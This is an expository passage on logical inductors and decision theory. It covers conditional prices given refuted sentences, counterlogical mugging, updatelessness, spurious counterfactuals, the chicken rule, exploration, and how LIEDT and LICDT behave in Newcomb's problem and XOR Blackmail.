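The original inductor, over the theory without B, still constrains prices. Once B is refuted, it forces the prices of B and of "A and B" down very fast, but it places no similar constraint on their ratio, which is the conditional price of A given B. The prices fall because a trader can sell B at no risk after the refutation, in any quantity it can write down. Suppose it sells 2ⁿ shares on day n. If the price of B were at least 2⁻ⁿ on infinitely many days, the trader would collect at least a dollar on each of those days and never have to pay anything back. The price of B must therefore drop below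 2⁻ⁿ and stay there, and the same argument applies to "A and B".

If the price of B is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Garrabrant and colleagues then set the conditional price to 1, which they describe as nonstandard but convenient. They suggest that readers may ignore such cases or justify the value by the principle of explosion. The convention gives both A and its negation a conditional probability of 1, so the two add up to 2. The cap at 1 can have the same effect when the price of B is small but positive. For example, if on some day the price of B is 0.0001, the price of "A and B" is 0.0003, and the price of "not A, and B" is 0.0002, both conditional prices are 1.

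If B is consistent with the theory, the conventions have no lasting effect, because the price of B can be zero on only finitely many days. If the theory refutes B, the conventions may determine the probabilities conditional on B from some day on. To see this, take any logical inductor, and let N be a day by which the published sentences rule out B. From day N on, change the price of B to zero and leave all other prices unchanged.

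The altered market is still a logical inductor. Suppose some trader exploited it. From day N on, this trader's bets on B make no difference, since a share of B costs nothing and is worth nothing in every plausible world. We can therefore write a copy of the trader for the original market that skips those bets and uses zero wherever the trader would look up a price of B from day N or later. The copy makes the same profits and losses, so it exploits the original market. But the original market is a logical inductor and cannot be exploited, so no trader exploits the altered market.

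In the altered market, every sentence has a conditional price of 1 given B from day N on. If the original market kept the price of B slightly above zero, one could instead leave that price unchanged and set the price of "A and B" to zero. The result is also a logical inductor, by the same argument, but the conditional price of A given B is now 0. The definition of a logical inductor therefore doesn't determine conditional prices given a refuted sentence.

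The days before the refutation don't help either, as long as we consider only one condition, because there are finitely many of them and a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days. So for any sentence that the theory refutes, there is a logical inductor whose conditional prices given that sentence are all 1 from the first day. If the sentence is the negation of Fermat's last theorem, this inductor assigns a conditional price of 1 even to "1 = 2", so its prices would never have matched the judgments of the number theorist of 1993.

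### Cheap conditions before the refutation

These examples are contrived, and one would not choose such an inductor. But an unmodified inductor can also have problems, well before a refutation arrives, because it is good at predicting which sentences are false.

Suppose an efficient program lists false sentences B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and finding the disproof of Bₙ takes 10ⁿ⁻¹ days. By provability induction, the price of Bₙ on day n still tends to zero, so for large n it is close to zero long before the disproof is found. The proof uses a trader that waits for a day n on which Bₙ costs more than some fixed ε, sells one share, and keeps the money when the disproof arrives. It then looks for another such day. It never has more than a dollar at risk, so it would exploit the market if prices above ε kept turning up.

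Alex Appel objects in the forum post *Counterfactual Induction* that traders can then distort conditional probabilities at very little cost. Suppose a share of B costs $0.001 and a share of "A and B" costs $0.0002, so the conditional price of A given B is 0.2. A trader can raise this to 0.8 by buying "A and B" until its price reaches $0.0008, paying at most $0.0008 a share. If B cost $0.50, the same change would require moving "A and B" from $0.10 to $0.40, at up to $0.40 a share.

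The number of shares the trader has to buy depends on how many the others are willing to sell. In an ordinary market, a trader that pushes a price to the wrong level loses money to those that push it back. Suppose 0.2 was the better estimate, and a second trader bets on it by selling one share of "A and B" for 0.08 cents and buying one share of B for 0.1 cents. Together these trades cost 0.02 cents and pay a dollar if B is true and A is false. But B is false, so they pay nothing. The second trader loses 0.02 cents despite having the better estimate, and the first loses 0.08 cents. Both would have lost the same amounts if 0.8 had been the better estimate.

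The total cost of distortion can also stay limited over a long series. If the price of Bₙ on day n fell in proportion to 1/n², starting from one dollar, a trader could buy one share of "Aₙ and Bₙ" every day at four fifths of that price and spend only about $1.32 in total. Provability induction doesn't guarantee any particular rate of decline, so the price might fall more slowly and the total might grow without limit. In that case, the trader could avoid any cost by selling 0.8 shares of Bₙ with each purchase. The two trades together form a conditional contract.

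Appel's objection shows that bad conditional prices can go unpunished, but not that they will occur. The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct combines the bets of all efficient traders, some of which push a given ratio up while others push it down. The distorting traders may roughly cancel out, or be too poor to matter next to traders that learned sensible ratios from similar cases where the condition was true. The theorems do not settle which of these happens when the condition is predictably false.

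A true condition can also have too low a price. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem in their discussion of calibration, where they consider conditioning each sentence in a sequence on how all the earlier ones turned out. If ten sentences are unpredictable and each has an even chance of being true, each of the 1,024 possible patterns of outcomes, including the true one, has a price of about 0.001, the same as B in the example above. Each further sentence halves the price, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the conditional probabilities may then be unreasonable. However, a contract on the true pattern does eventually pay out, so a trader with a good estimate can gain from it.

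Appel also objects to the division itself. Someone who wonders how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and asks what happens to pencils. She doesn't estimate the probability of a shortage together with cheaper pencils and then divide by the probability of a shortage. People seem to start from the conditional judgement and use it to work out how likely the combination is. A reasoner need not work as people do, but this psychological observation suggests a way around the problem, because a conditional judgement that doesn't come from dividing two tiny prices need not inherit their errors. Appel's proposal replaces the division with a comparison of proof lengths.

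### What Garrabrant and colleagues expect

Garrabrant and colleagues list counterpossible questions among their open problems and call their algorithm's performance on them "interesting but unclear". They see intuitive reasons for optimism. They argue that the inductor's beliefs must allow for Fermat's last theorem being false until the published theorems rule out every world in which it is false, and that these beliefs are probably reasonable if the proof takes a long time to appear. They add that they have no guarantee of this.

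The first part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. While worlds in which the theorem fails remain plausible, a trader that sells the theorem's negation risks a loss, which discourages very low prices but doesn't rule them out. An inductor may price the negation at zero on any finite number of days, and provability induction pushes the price down if the negation belongs to a recognisable list of false sentences. The argument is most convincing for an isolated conjecture that stays unsettled for a long time, as Fermat's last theorem did, and least convincing for a condition like "helper(n) = 17" on even inputs, where the inductor learns that the answer is always no.

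The claim that the beliefs are probably reasonable depends on what the inductor has learned from other sentences. A well-trained inductor might have seen many cases in which a counterexample to one conjecture led to a counterexample to another, and its traders could have profited from the pattern whenever the condition turned out to be true. The pattern would plausibly carry over to Fermat's last theorem, since no one betting in 1993 could tell that the condition was false. But this argument relies on the inductor generalising from other cases, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require it to generalise well in any single case.

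The altered markets show that no theorem covering all logical inductors can guarantee a reasonable answer about a particular refuted sentence. A theorem might still hold for Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, or for inductors that meet some further requirement. It would probably have to be limited to prices set after the inductor has learned enough about the subject and before the price of the condition has fallen close to zero.

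## Answering from beliefs held before the refutation

An inductor is a fixed procedure, so anyone can recover its old prices by running it again from day 1. This suggests a simple way to answer questions about a refuted claim. If the deductive process refutes B on day N, we can take the conditional price of A given B on some earlier day as the probability that A would hold if B did. For Fermat's last theorem, this means using the number theorist's beliefs from 1993 and disregarding everything she learned afterwards.

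On a well-chosen day, the price of B has not yet fallen close to zero. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a further reason for going back to earlier beliefs. When we ask what would happen if an agent acted differently, we usually stand outside its situation, where we can put a different agent in its place and work out the result. The agent can't view itself from outside, but an early stage of its inductor comes close to doing so because it hasn't yet worked out what the agent will do. Demski adds that each level of processing power gives a different version of the problem, and that none stands out as the correct one.

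A conjecture on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, offers a possible explanation for why inductors that have run only briefly often seem to answer such questions well. It treats mathematics as a network of sentences linked by single steps of inference, so a proof is a path that starts from something trivially true. If the condition is nearer to the consequence than to the axioms, a search will probably find the path from the condition to the consequence before it finds a separate proof of the consequence. By the same reasoning, it should find that path before it refutes the condition.

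Suppose prg runs helper and returns 2 if helper returns 17. This link is easy to see from prg's code, but refuting "helper returned 17" may require tracing billions of steps. The inductor can therefore assign the link high probability long before it determines helper's output. The supposition that 5 + 7 = 13 is much less promising, because the axioms refute it in a few lines and most consequences worth asking about take longer to derive.

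The conjecture has no proof. It came from an attempt to define logical counterfactuals by cutting links in the network so that no indirect path could refute the condition. Its author could not say which links to cut for a given sentence. Distance in the network also depends on the rules of inference, since a new rule can shorten a long path.

### Which day to consult

A mathematician in 1970 did not know whether Fermat's last theorem was true, but she also had no proof connecting it with elliptic curves, because Ribet's came sixteen years later. Supposing the theorem false would therefore hardly have changed her probability that a non-modular elliptic curve exists. An inductor's beliefs from its first days are even less useful, because it has not yet assigned probabilities to most sentences.

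Later prices reflect more connections, but the price of a false statement may fall before the statement is refuted. For example, "helper(n) = 17" is never true on even inputs. If its price on those inputs falls before prices reflect what prg does with helper's output, there is no day on which prices reflect that connection and the price of "helper(n) = 17" has not yet fallen.

No theorem can guarantee that a logical inductor's prices are good on a particular day, since a logical inductor remains one when its prices change on finitely many days. But suppose a rule answers the nth question in a series using the prices of day f(n). If f(n) grows without limit, the rule uses prices from any finite set of bad days for only finitely many questions. Theorems about the long run may then apply to the series, though they still don't guarantee that any single answer is good.

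The last day before each refutation has the most information, but it is also the day when the inductor is most likely to have predicted the refutation. Using that day would also make comparisons unreliable. If the process refutes "the agent takes the left path" on day 40 and "the agent takes the middle path" on day 60, the two answers use different information, and the middle path may look better only because of information the market gained on day 50.

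Going back to the old prices also discards whatever people have proved since. Suppose a mathematician in 2005 proves that every non-modular elliptic curve would have some further property. Her lemma bears on what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but the prices of 1993 don't reflect it. One could condition those prices on the lemma as well as on B. But Wiles's result that the relevant curves are modular is also a later theorem about elliptic curves, and together with Ribet's result it refutes B. Someone therefore has to choose which later theorems to readmit, and using the old prices was supposed to avoid having to choose what to hold fixed.

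### Counterlogical mugging

In some decision problems, an agent seems to do better by acting on its older beliefs than by acting on its newer, more accurate ones. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Diffractor (2024), a pseudonymous forum writer, describes in the series *UDT1.01*. Omega, an imaginary and nearly perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $10. On heads, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

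Counterlogical mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Before knowing whether the trillionth digit of π was odd or even, Omega committed to asking the agent for $10 if it was even and paying the agent $100 if it was odd, on the same terms as with the coin. The digit turns out to be even. The payoffs below assume that Omega predicts correctly, and the average uses the probability of 1/2 that the agent gave each case before anyone computed the digit.

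| Policy | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$100 | −$10 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on the digit gives "odd" a probability of zero, so it compares losing $10 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned the digit, so it pays. Here it ends up $10 poorer, and the world in which it would have collected $100 is mathematically impossible. But over a hundred such offers on different digits, about half of them odd, it would gain around $4,500, while the updating agent would gain nothing.

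Wei Dai's version of the problem makes the case for paying clearer. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, someone has to write the decision algorithm before she can compute the digit, although the finished program will be able to compute it. At even odds, she wants a program that pays even when it is shown a proof that it has lost. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* concludes that a clever agent that refuses to pay is unstable in a certain sense, because a less clever agent would not have designed it as a successor. The designer would still want its successor to calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet. An updateless agent can therefore learn the digit and use it, as long as its earlier self would have approved of that use.

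It is much less clear which facts deserve this treatment. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, one reader asks whether the agent should still pay if the digit of π is replaced by "the smallest non-negative integer", or just by "0". Few people would pay then, but any line between 0 and the trillionth digit of π has to depend on how much the agent could work out when it fixed its policy, and therefore on the choice of day.

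Another reader, commenting on the post about Wei Dai's problem, doubts that the problem is well defined. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent always checks before paying. Omega then has to know what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, although no correct calculation could show that it is. Omega could imagine a faulty calculation, but this is hard to specify consistently for a logical inductor, because its traders may compute π by many methods, some of them unrecognisable as calculations of π. If Omega imagines errors in only the obvious methods, traders using the others keep betting on the true digit, and Omega's prediction depends on how the traders happen to do arithmetic.

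The objection does not apply if Omega fixes its prediction early enough. Suppose that on Monday nobody can compute the digit, and Omega estimates how likely the agent is to pay on Friday given that the digit is even. Because the digit could still be even as far as anyone knows, this is an ordinary conditional probability, and nobody has to imagine a false calculation. On Friday everybody computes the digit. If it is odd, Omega pays $100 with the probability it fixed on Monday. If it is even, the agent chooses whether to hand over $10. An agent that reliably pays still averages $45, while one that refuses averages nothing.

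### No way back to a prior

In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*, described two obstacles for agents that use a logical inductor to make decisions. One is that such an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. The other is that nobody knows how to make it updateless about computations.

Garrabrant illustrates the second obstacle with an agent that takes either $5 or $10. The agent knows a random bit, 0 or 1. A predictor is much more powerful than the agent but does not know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a bonus of 100 × q¹⁰⁰⁰ dollars, where q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the $5 when the bit is 0. Because the exponent is so large, the bonus is large only if the predictor is almost certain. The bonus is less than a cent at q = 0.99 and $100 at q = 1.

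| Policy, correctly predicted | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The agent nevertheless ends up taking $10 almost every time. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to win, so the larger sum looks better. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone with nothing to hide may still decline to answer a question, even though people may think less of her for it, so that her silence on other occasions reveals nothing.

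A Bayesian agent can solve this problem because its beliefs are a prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything, conditioned on what it has seen. It can return to the prior and pick the best policy from there. This would work for a random bit, but not when the agent learns the result of a computation. A logical inductor's prices change as proofs arrive and traders gain or lose money, and it has no stored set of beliefs that includes everything it now knows except one digit. It could return to its prices from before it learned the digit, but it would then lose everything else it has learned since.

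Garrabrant tried to supply the missing prior with a universal inductor, which spreads its probability over all consistent ways of assigning true and false to sentences and receives no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this failed. A short program can print the digits of π, but printing a sequence that matches π for a very long time and then departs from it takes a more complicated program. A powerful universal inductor therefore expects a sequence that starts like π to continue like π, even if nobody has told it which axioms hold. The inductor is uncertain about which theory is true, but the mugging requires uncertainty about the output of a computation.

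In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant gives a more general reason for the difficulty. The usual models of an updateless agent assume logical omniscience, so the agent at the start is as capable as it will ever be, and its later selves can follow its instructions without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics starts out weaker than its later selves and cannot list the right response to every theorem it might prove, so it has to hand control to a more powerful successor that it does not understand.

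### Choosing a policy on an early day

Demski has offered two substitutes. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, the agent considers a series of muggings on consecutive digits of π and adopts the strategy with the best average result so far. When the payment is $100 and the prize is $10,000, always paying earns about $4,950 a round, so the agent pays without pretending not to know a digit. But the method assumes a trusted account of what each strategy would have earned, which is itself a theory of logical counterfactuals. It also depends on which problems are in the series: if the series contains only digits that are even, the same agent refuses to pay in the same situation.

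Demski's other substitute, policy selection, applies the earlier-belief proposal. For the nth decision problem, the agent runs its inductor only to an early day f(n) and uses those prices to estimate how well each of several policies would do. A policy is a program that reads the much later prices of day n and returns an action. The agent follows the policy with the highest estimate. This loses less information than answering from the old prices alone, because lemmas proved after day f(n) can still influence the action if the chosen policy uses them.

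An agent using policy selection pays in the counterlogical mugging as long as the market cannot compute the digit by day f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays on easier digits, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies and must take seriously possibilities to which a better-informed market would give little probability. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f.

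Richard Ngo asked in the comments why the agent should not use an even earlier day to decide how to use day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra layers may help in particular cases but do not change the trade-off between a state so early that it reflects too little information and one so late that it reflects too much. No general rule can find the right point between them without already specifying which information the agent ought to use. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very beginning and deciding immediately how to respond to each one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for it to recognise them.

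### Questions to an earlier self

An agent that defers to its early beliefs will sometimes need a belief about a sentence it had not priced at the time. On day n, an ordinary logical inductor has priced a number of sentences that grows only polynomially with n, while the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Computing even one price requires computing the whole day's market, because traders' bets can depend on any of the prices. Diffractor proposes treating the early inductor as an algorithm that the later inductor can query. Given a sentence, the algorithm computes the price that sentence would have had on the early day.

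The early self needs more time to read a longer question. With enough time, though, it would compute the trillionth digit of π and refuse to pay. Diffractor calls this risk computation smuggling, in which extra thinking changes beliefs that are supposed to stay fixed. To prevent it, Diffractor lets thinking time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. A question about the trillionth digit allows roughly 12 units of time and one about the quadrillionth roughly 15, far too little to compute either digit.

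This limit answers the reader who asked about 0. The agent keeps its money if Omega bets on the third digit of π, or on whether 206,892,346 is even, because it can work these out almost as soon as it understands them. It also keeps its money if Omega spends months spelling out "the 1 + 1 + 1 … th digit", because the agent has had time to compute the digit by the time Omega finishes. The rule is attractive, but it makes the decision depend on notation, such as whether a large number is given a short name or a long one.

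To build such an inductor, Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where every sentence n symbols long has a room on floor n. Traders start at the bottom with some money and move up. A bet on a given floor may depend only on the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, from the same day or earlier, so finding one price requires only finitely many others. On each floor, a trader can spend only what it carried up and what it left there the day before, so it can't overdraw its budget, however many sentences are on the floors above.

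The arrangement prevents traders from using the price of a long sentence to correct the price of a shorter one, even when the first shows that the second is wrong. A trader guarding infinitely many floors can leave only a little money on each, so above some floor it has almost nothing left to spend, and a richer, more patient trader can set the prices. Diffractor therefore expects early beliefs about extremely long sentences to be worthless. Distorting a low price also costs as little in the hotel as in an ordinary market, so an old conditional price for a refuted claim may not be sensible.

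The early self should not decide everything either. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* states that leaving a decision to the later self assumes the early self rates choosing an action now no higher than it expects the later self to rate that action. This assumption fails if the later self's estimates are predictably bad. It also fails against a simple opponent that can see a commitment made today but cannot foresee what the later self will do. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but the series page lists five.

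### Whether to be updateless about logic at all

Soto returned to the trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better, but others can sometimes exploit that dependence. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide in advance which facts may affect which actions, and that agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently and may fail to coordinate.

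One commenter would give up updatelessness about mathematics. The agent would stay updateless about what it observes but update freely on what it calculates, so thinking would never put it at a disadvantage. It would refuse to pay in the counterlogical mugging, a loss the commenter accepts because such offers seem rare. Soto answers that bargaining between agents that predict each other may raise the same issue more often, and doubts that anyone can sharply separate calculation from observation. The commenter sees no such difficulty for an agent with a defined channel for observations, and the line does seem clear enough in that case. But an agent that updates freely on its calculations has no use for its earlier beliefs about refuted claims, so this position does not address the counterfactual question.

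*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which updateless agents would keep their decision theory instead of rewriting themselves. Its theorem assumes logical omniscience, according to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed note that tries to weaken those conditions for agents built on logical inductors. If so, the theorem does not cover an agent that is unsure of a digit of π.

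## Agents that condition on their own actions

The other obstacle Garrabrant described in 2017 is that an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. He illustrates it with an agent that chooses between $5 and $10, with utility 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. Each day the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking each option. (An inductor can price a quantity between 0 and 1 much as it prices a sentence, using a share that pays the quantity's value in dollars.) The agent takes the $5 if that option has the higher expected utility, and otherwise takes the $10.

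Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors the agent settles on the $5 and never learns to take the $10. He builds an inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the money. Every day this trader spends all of it on conditional contracts, which hold the expected utility of the $5 at 0.5 and that of the $10 near 0. The bets on the $5 are accurate, so they cost the trader nothing in the long run. The bets on the $10 are badly wrong, because the trader is selling for almost nothing a contract that would pay a dollar if the agent took the $10. But the agent takes the $5 because its expected utility is higher, so the contracts on the $10 lapse and everyone gets a refund. The next day the trader is as rich as before and makes the same bets again. Traders with a better estimate buy the contracts on the $10 but never collect on them, so they never become rich enough to move the price.

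The belief that the $10 is worthless is a spurious counterfactual, a false belief about an untaken action that persists because it keeps the agent from taking that action.

This wrong conditional price is consistent with everything required of a logical inductor. There is a short proof that the agent's utility is 1 if it takes the $10, so the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" tends to zero. But the price of "the agent takes the $10" also tends to zero, and the ratio of the two, which is the conditional price, can stay badly wrong. The same can happen with any condition that is predictably false. In this case, the condition is false because the wrong conditional price leads the agent not to take the $10.

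In the discussion of Garrabrant's example, one commenter proposed an inductor that gives probability 1 to everything already proved and obeys propositional logic on every day, not just in the limit. "The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" would then have probability exactly zero, and the expected payoff of taking the $10 would be correct as long as taking it had positive probability. This works when the agent can prove what an action pays, but not when it has to generalise from experience, which is the main reason for giving it an inductor.

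Another commenter asked whether it is fair to test the agent with a trader that holds most of the money. The reply was that nobody can analyse the dynamics of inductors precisely enough to do much better than consider a worst case. Changing the order in which the inductor lists its traders, which determines how much money each one starts with, would avoid the failure, and a more recent forum essay concludes that the agent may just strongly prefer the $5. I find that conclusion unconvincing because the agent's code compares expected utilities, and the expectation it uses for the $10 is false.

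### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

Agents that rely on proofs had the same problem before logical inductors existed. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a model by Vladimir Slepnev in which an agent has its own source code, the source code of its environment, and an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes this action, its utility is u", and then takes the action with the highest u. This is the "if" of classical logic, so the sentence is true whenever the agent does not take the action.

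When offered a choice between $5 and $10, the agent may take the $5 because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA also proves φ.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then PA proves that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore, by explosion, that it gets nothing if it takes the $10.
3. The agent finds this proof and a proof that the $5 pays $5, so it takes the $5.
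4. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so PA proves that if "the agent takes the $5" is provable, the agent takes the $5.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. If the theorems of PA are true, it does.

Step 4 requires PA to prove that the agent would find the proof that taking the $10 pays nothing before any proof that it pays $10. Without this or similar information about the search order, the argument fails. If it worked for every search order, one could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

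Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. Doing so would make a theorem of PA false, so if PA's theorems are true, no such proof exists. The explosion in step 2 then never starts, and the agent finds only the correct payoffs. People call this the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe, because the agent threatens to falsify any proof that it won't take an action.

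Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent of this kind, if it knows its own search order, can guarantee the best action only if it first looks, for every action, for a proof that the action leads to the best conceivable outcome. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, since an agent that found a false proof of that kind would take an action that PA had proved it would not take. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst, also meets this condition. An agent that instead begins by looking for proofs that the $10 pays nothing and that the $5 pays $5 ends up with the $5.

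Benson-Tilsen nevertheless finds the rule unappealing, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. If the agent used probabilities instead of proofs, the corresponding rule would be to take any action with probability zero. In a framework that Paul Christiano and others developed in 2013, this rule might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal amount.

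### Exploration

Garrabrant's repair uses a low price in place of the missing proof. His modified agent takes an action whenever the inductor's price for "the agent takes this action" falls below a small number ε, and otherwise compares expectations as before. This agent does learn to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of the days.

Demski analyses agents that use a self-referential sentence to decide when to explore. The sentence is true exactly when its own price on that day is below ε, a condition that the language of arithmetic can express. The agent explores when the sentence is true and otherwise takes the action it rates best.

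Suppose ε is 0.01. If the inductor kept pricing the sentence at half a cent, the sentence would be true, and a trader could buy shares for half a cent that pay a dollar. If the price stayed at two cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader could sell worthless shares for two cents. The price therefore settles at about one cent. Traders can't exploit tiny differences in price, because their bets have to vary continuously with the price, while the truth of the sentence flips at exactly one cent. The sentence also has to be true on about 1% of days, or a trader could profit by steadily buying or selling at one cent. So the inductor can't predict exploration much better than by giving it a 1% chance every day. Neither can any other efficient program, since a trader could use its predictions to profit.

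When the agent explores, it takes the action to which the inductor assigns the lowest probability, given that the agent explores. If past exploration had mostly led to the $5, the inductor would assign a lower probability to the $10, and the agent would take the $10. With k actions, the agent therefore takes each one on at least a fraction ε/k of days in the long run, or one day in 200 when ε is 0.01 and there are two actions.

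Exploration ruins the rich trader, because every time the agent takes the $10, the trader owes about a dollar on each of its contracts on that action. Exploration also keeps the price of "the agent takes the $10" above a fixed positive number, so the inductor's conditional expectation can't remain biased, and it converges to 1. A commenter asked whether the inductor could instead be made to assign every action a positive probability. That would not be enough, because a contract costs its seller nothing until the agent takes the action.

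Demski points out that the price rule is close to the chicken rule with belief in place of proof. An inductor eventually predicts theorems as fast as any given proof system can prove them, so in the long run the agent applies the chicken rule to every proof system at once. A proof-based agent with a sound theory never has to act on the chicken rule, but an agent with an inductor has to repeatedly take actions it rates badly to keep its beliefs about them accurate.

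### LIEDT and Newcomb's problem

Exploration keeps the conditional expectations well defined, so they can be used to build versions of the two main decision theories. LIEDT applies evidential decision theory, using a logical inductor to estimate each action's expected utility given that the agent takes it. LICDT aims to imitate causal decision theory by conditioning on the agent exploring and taking the action. As in a randomised trial, an action taken at random shouldn't be evidence about its own hidden causes. Both agents also take account of their observations, which the deductive process publishes along with the theorems. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed the two designs soon after logical induction appeared, mainly as baselines for better ones.

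The standard case in favour of evidential decision theory is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Evidential decision theory usually recommends taking only the closed box (one-boxing), because doing so is good evidence that the large sum is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both (two-boxing), because the choice can't change what the closed box contains.

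In Demski's version, the predictor is the agent's own inductor. Let p be the price of "the agent one-boxes" on the day of the decision. The agent's utility is 10p − 1 if it one-boxes and 10p if it two-boxes. (The predictor fills the box with probability p, and one-boxing means giving up a sum worth 1.)

Demski proves that LIEDT learns to two-box on every day when it doesn't explore. The inductor can look up its own price p, which doesn't depend on the agent's action. Because of exploration, the agent takes both actions often enough for the inductor to learn their utilities. The expected utility of one-boxing therefore approaches 10p − 1, and that of two-boxing approaches 10p. (Demski's proof omits the factor of 10, which doesn't affect the comparison.) With exploration on 1% of days, p falls to about 0.005, and the agent gets a utility of about 0.05 a day, compared with 9 for an agent that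 always one-boxes.

LIEDT gets so little because it knows its own policy too well. Usually, the agent's action is evidence about the prediction because both depend on how the agent decides. But once the agent's inductor has learned how the agent decides, the agent already knows what the predictor will expect. It is uncertain only about whether it will explore that day, which this predictor doesn't know either.

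If the predictor knows the agent's action exactly, even when the agent is exploring, one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0, and both LIEDT and LICDT one-box. Demski concludes that the usual verdict about evidential decision theory presupposes an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. This verdict depends on the assumption that the agent is unsure what its own algorithm will return but sure that the prediction matches it.

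The same effect can destroy cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using a logical inductor in games between programs, where the price of "the opponent cooperates" gives an agent a degree of confidence before it has a proof. Garrabrant considers LIEDT in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to copy its move. Suppose both begin by cooperating. The opponent can't predict when LIEDT will explore, so it still cooperates on days when LIEDT defects at random, and LIEDT gets a high payoff from those defections. LIEDT learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects as well, but this change is too gradual for LIEDT to connect it with its own action on any particular day.

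### LICDT and XOR Blackmail

XOR Blackmail is supposed to show the opposite weakness, a case where causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory. In Demski's version, each round has a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2 and that the agent can't predict. A researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent. He sends the agent a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster happens, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The letter asks for a payment of 1. The agent knows this rule, and paying doesn't affect whether the disaster happens.

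| Policy | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | letter arrives, −1 | no letter, −2 | −1.01 |
| Refuse when asked | no letter, 0 | letter arrives, −2 | −0.02 |

Refusing is the better policy, and causal decision theory refuses. Evidential decision theory pays because, once the agent has received the letter, paying implies that there is no disaster.

Demski proves that LICDT learns to pay. LICDT judges each action by the rounds in which it received the letter and took that action while exploring. The researcher predicts exploration too, so in these rounds there was no disaster when LICDT paid, and it lost 1, but there was a disaster when it refused, and it lost 2. The inductor learns both figures, and the agent pays from then on. Randomising the action, which was meant to remove this sort of correlation, can't do so when the researcher decides whether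 to send the letter by predicting the random choice.

According to Demski, LIEDT also pays when the researcher predicts perfectly, and both agents refuse when he is fallible. He did not prove this.

Later, Demski noticed that the agents may refuse even a perfect predictor, though for a bad reason. Suppose that the agent explores by playing chicken with its own beliefs, refusing whenever it is more than 99% sure that it will pay, and that the disaster happens in only one round in a million. If the agent paid in one round in a thousand, about a thousand letters in every million rounds would end in payment and at most about one in refusal. After a letter arrived, the inductor would be about 99.9% sure that the agent would pay, so the agent would refuse. The 99% limit therefore keeps the agent from paying in more than about one round in ten thousand. In most rounds, the researcher predicts a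 refusal and sends nothing.

Refusing leaves the agent better off, but it refuses because it is so confident that it will pay. This good result depends on a conflict between its beliefs and its exploration rule, and the same conflict is harmful in other problems.

### When the two agents agree

Demski argues that the evidential agent that two-boxes and the causal agent that gives in to blackmail are both reasonable versions of their theories, even though they look like failed imitations. On this account, their unusual behaviour comes from self-knowledge.

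Demski compares this self-knowledge to ratifiability, a condition that Richard Jeffrey proposed as an amendment to evidential decision theory. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that knows it will make that choice. An agent that already knows its decision gets no evidence from it about its own character, habits or upbringing, or about anyone who used those to predict the decision. Such an agent usually acts as causal decision theory recommends. Some problems have no ratifiable action. For example, an agent playing rock-paper-scissors against an equally clever opponent would want to play something else if it expected to play rock. In such cases, Demski lets the agent settle on a mixture of actions, so that it knows the probability of each action but not which one it will take.

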